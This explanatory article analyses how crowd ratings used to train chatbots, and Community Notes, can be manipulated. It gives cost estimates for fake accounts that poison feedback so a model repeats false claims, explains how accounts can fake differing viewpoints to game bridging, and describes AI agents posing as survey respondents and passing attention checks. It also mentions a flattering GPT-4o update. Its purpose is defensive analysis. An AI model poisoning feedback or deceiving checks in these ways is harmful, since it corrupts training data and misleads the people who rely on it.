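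*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an account with the verified phone number required by Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, costs $3 a month. Accounts for paid AI-training work cost more. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found sellers asking $25 for an Indian account at the annotation company Outlier and $70 for another that supposedly paid better. The reporters paid $100 for the $70 account and never received it, so asking prices are a rough guide at best.

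| Votes counted per account | Accounts needed for 300 votes | Cost at $3 each | Cost at $70 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | $30 | $700 |
| 5 | 60 | $180 | $4,200 |
| 1 | 300 | $900 | $21,000 |

A cap can also backfire if honest people vote a lot. Suppose the 1,000 honest votes came from 100 people who cast ten each. A cap of five would leave 500 of those votes, split 450 to 50. An operator with 60 accounts could then add 300 votes to the smaller side, making it 450 to 350. That is a gap of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.81 with no cap. The platform should set the cap near the number of votes an ordinary honest user casts.

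On obscure subjects, an attack is cheap even when each account's ratings are capped. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned ratings made a model usually choose a false headline. With a cap of five ratings per account, that attack would take 20 accounts, which would cost $60 at the phone-number price. A cap per person would be stronger than a cap per account, but it needs something like a personhood credential, or a limit based on social links, as in SumUp.

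### Trimming votes and taking medians

Robust statistical methods are designed to limit the damage from bad data without identifying which data are bad. The simplest method is trimming, which discards the most extreme observations. If the platform discarded the 300 most surprising votes during the attack, it would remove 300 of the 400 votes for b and restore the original count of 900 to 100. But it would have to know how many votes to discard. If it discarded 100 on a day without an attack, it would remove all the honest votes for b, and the result would look unanimous.

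No method can fully solve this problem from the votes alone. Suppose the platform somehow knows that 300 of the 1,300 votes are fake, but not which ones. If all the fakes favour b, the honest count is 900 to 100 and the gap is 2.20. If they all favour a, the honest count is 600 to 400 and the gap is 0.41. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. In general, if a share ε of votes is fake and a share s of all votes favours answer a, then

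(s − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ honest share for a ≤ s / (1 − ε)

as long as both limits lie between 0 and 1. The width of this range is ε / (1 − ε), however many votes the platform collects.

Researchers have also designed corruption-robust methods for learning from preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes work that assumes an attacker can control a fraction ε of the comparisons, sometimes including the answers as well as the labels. The voting example is a simple case of the same problem, so error bounds for these methods must also include some error that grows with ε and that more data can't remove. A small overall ε also offers little protection if the fake ratings all concern one obscure claim.

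A median across raters works better when each rater has judged many answers. Suppose seven honest annotators' comparisons imply gaps of 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 between two styles of answer. Both the mean and the median are 2.2. If two fake annotators each report a gap of −6, the mean falls to 0.38, but the median only falls to 2.0. Eight fake annotators would outnumber the honest ones and could set the median to any value. The method is therefore most useful for paid staff whose identities the company has checked, and much less useful for users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down once a month.

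A median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 raters slightly prefer answers laid out as tables, with a gap of 0.5, while 20 who use screen readers strongly dislike them, with a gap of −3. The mean is −0.2, which is against tables, but the median is 0.5, which is in favour of them. The rule that protects the seven annotators from two liars also lets the slight preference of the 80 raters override the strong objections of the other 20.

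### Raters who gain by exaggerating

Real people with only one account each can also mislead a developer by overstating their preferences. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about brevity. Style A scores 0.5 on both. Style B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both annotators are honest, style A wins with a total value of 1 to style B's 0.75.

If the first annotator pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like accuracy, the reported value of style A falls to 0.5 and style B wins. The first annotator's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that an existing method is not strategyproof, because an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single annotator who misreports can make that method's result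 almost arbitrarily bad.

Preventing this completely can mean giving up much of the possible benefit. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one person works badly when everyone else wants the opposite. When raters mostly agree, the loss can be much smaller.

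The paper's alternative is a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. It assumes that preferences are linear and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. With d features and n comparisons per rater, and leaving out constants, logarithms and terms for how well the data cover the possible answers, the guarantees are

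gain from lying ≲ √(d / n)

loss compared with the best model ≲ √(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on what a liar can gain. Hiring more raters has a limited benefit. Going from 100 to 400 raters halves the √(d / k) term, but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the other term from growing. These are upper limits, so the method may do better in practice.

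The strategyproofness guarantee covers a single rater who misreports, but not an operator with many accounts. Someone who controls most of the accounts also controls the median rating, so the method still needs protection against fake accounts (sybils).

### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes uses a different rule. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. In March 2022, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain, the system replaced majority rule with bridging, which requires support from people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

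rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software learns all these values from past ratings. Viewpoint is a single number that usually corresponds to political leaning. X shows a note publicly only if its helpfulness score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

The rule amounts to fitting a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate a note 1 (helpful), and ten with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate it 0. The line's height at the centre is 0.5, and that height determines the note's helpfulness once the software subtracts the averages. If the ten opponents also rated the note helpful, the height would rise to 1. Another 900 helpful ratings from the first side would not move the line, so large numbers of fake votes from one side are almost useless.

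An operator can instead make fake accounts appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that first rated other notes to give themselves different apparent viewpoints, then all supported the same target note. After 100 ratings each, 100 such accounts covered most of the normal range of viewpoints. Fewer than ten fake ratings could then push between 7.0% and 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings across the threshold, but could not do this for any note that raters had already judged clearly unhelpful.

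They put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers. This excludes the cost of building each account's rating history. At their rate of five cents a rating, 1,000 earlier ratings would add $50, though the operator could reuse the accounts. They tested only the core formula. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that often rate the same notes. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but the fake viewpoints would meet that requirement.

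Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has adopted their main proposal. The system now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If it asked a random 1% of accounts about each note, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. The paper doesn't report how well this has worked.

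A chatbot company could defend against fake ratings by comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users volunteer with ratings it requests on randomly chosen answers. Attackers couldn't count on being asked to rate the answer to the prompt they were targeting. If the company requested ratings on 1% of answers, they would have to prompt the chatbot about 100 times for each request.

Bridging is weaker against people who want to suppress something, because either side can withhold its support. In a simulation from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters blocked all helpful notes with a particular slant once they made up about 20% of raters. Other notes were unaffected, so the platform might notice that one kind of note had disappeared. But some honest contributors behave similarly. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that contributors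 are especially likely to flag and rate content they disagree with.

For AI feedback, bridging would require people with different views to rate the same answers, which is possible on a leaderboard or with a shared set of test prompts. Bridging would protect a minority only if the viewpoint score captures its disagreement with the majority. The screen-reader users in the earlier example would be spread across both sides of a left-to-right scale, so the rule would treat their shared complaint as noise. Adding more viewpoint scores might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software could then learn differences in tone or humour instead of real divisions.

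### Checking paid annotators

Companies often check annotators by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, used four test questions chosen from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Such questions catch people who click at random, but someone who flips only a few labels can pass them. An annotator who flips 5% of labels would get one of 20 random test questions wrong on average, the same as an honest annotator who makes mistakes 5% of the time. Companies would do better to choose test questions on subjects an attacker is likely to target, such as whether a model should refuse to help with a crime.

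Another check compares annotators with each other. A common agreement score corrects for chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by guessing, their agreement score, corrected for guessing, is 0.6. A low score can mean that the question is hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers disagreed more on texts that had divided other human annotators. Language models agreed with those other annotators more often than the crowd workers did, so ranking people by agreement could reward those who paste in a chatbot's answers.

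Having three people label each pair and taking the majority label is more effective. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group that flips every label on one subject, and the company assigns pairs at random. With one annotator per pair, the group changes 10% of the labels on that subject. With three, it changes the label only when at least two annotators are members, which happens for 2.8% of pairs, but labelling costs three times as much.

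If an honest 10% of annotators share an unusual view, majority voting also reduces their influence to 2.8%. If the company keeps every annotator's labels, not just the majority label, it can at least check whether the dissenters are consistent and what they have in common.

A company can also limit how much each annotator labels. In the 900-to-100 example, an attacker must flip at least 400 labels to produce a tie. If no annotator handles more than 20 of those comparisons, at least 20 annotators have to cooperate. The 400-label minimum follows from a theorem by Yang and colleagues, who also give tests that can certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a particular target. These results apply only to their simplified model.

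### When the annotator is an AI

An annotator can also use a language model to do the whole job. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, pauses as if reading, and makes occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers that show whether someone is reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed such checks to catch inattentive people, not attackers who adapt.

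Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many were taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and related ones overstate the danger and confuse different risks, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Later measurements vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| What the study counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
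| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of pasted AI text, or admitted AI use, in summer 2025 | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |
| Failing any of five tests for AI agents, in a 2026 paper | 41.0% | 6.0–19.6% on six platforms |
| Text that Prolific's own tool judged unlikely to be human | about 16% | under 1% across 12 companies |

The first row comes from Xu and Malkin, who had no proof of which answers AI had written. The middle row is the most informative because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tested 211 people in person for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). Of those, 2.4% failed, so some of the 6.0% who failed on Prolific were probably human. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study behind the last row, which Prolific funded. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's tool.

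Zhang and colleagues caught every agent whose designers didn't know the tests. One designer who did know them, and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers consider it unprofitable. But someone who wants influence may be willing to lose money, and 300 fake responses would cost about $1,900.

Xu and Malkin's most effective test relied on typing, so it can't help when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers. Completion speed may not help either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey of researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), 44 of 100 respondents with relevant experience had seen AI-written answers, and 28 of those 44 listed unusually fast completion as a sign. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's data typically took longer than others, though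 the difference could be due to chance.

These studies examined surveys, not the labelling of chatbot answers. The evidence from AI training is older and less exact. Futurism reports that internal documents from the data company Scale AI describe contractors on a Google project submitting gibberish and ChatGPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. Many still got paid. Identity checks have since become stricter, at least at Outlier, which Scale AI owns. One man told AlgorithmWatch that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

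### Filtering the ratings

A developer can also screen ratings by looking at the prompt and answer that were rated. The attack that Hillel and colleagues tested needs prompts that give the model a false statement to repeat, so a filter could ignore ratings of answers whose claims came from the user's own prompt. This would also discard many honest ratings, such as those from people who paste in an article and ask for a summary, but a developer with plenty of ratings could probably do without them. An attacker who can get the model to make the false claim without stating it in the prompt would get past the filter.

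Shi and colleagues ranked answer pairs by safety to choose which labels to flip, and the same ranking can also find suspicious labels. It compares how strongly the chosen and rejected answers show 32 safety-related features, out of 16,384 that the researchers extracted from the reward model, so a pair with a flipped safety label should rank near the bottom. However, they tested removing low-ranked pairs only on the original data, not on data an attacker had altered. The developer also has to know which subject to protect, since safety-related features won't reveal a campaign to promote a brand.

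Some of the lowest-ranked pairs will reflect honest votes. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses may reasonably prefer a direct answer to a refusal, and the ranking could treat that vote as noise. If the developer deletes all the low-ranked pairs, the model may learn to refuse nurses' questions more often. Having people who know the subject review a sample of these pairs would help separate honest votes from fraud.

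### Testing the model before release

General tests are unlikely to reveal a narrow attack, so a developer needs to know what to test for. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

One of X's safeguards for Community Notes recalculates the scores without a suspicious group's ratings and looks for notes whose scores change a lot. To find a campaign's aim in a similar way, a developer could train two small reward models, one with the group's ratings and one without, then list the answers whose scores differ most. If most of them praise the same company, the aim is clear even if nobody had thought to test for it. An honest group with unusual needs would also change the scores, so a person has to read the list before anyone deletes the ratings.

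The developer can then ask a few trusted people to compare the old and new models on those subjects. If the models are equally good, chance typically moves the result of 400 comparisons by about 2.5 percentage points, so a shift from 50% to 60% would stand out. Without such a test, the developer has to rely on users to notice the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a false claim about an obscure company could go unnoticed for much longer.
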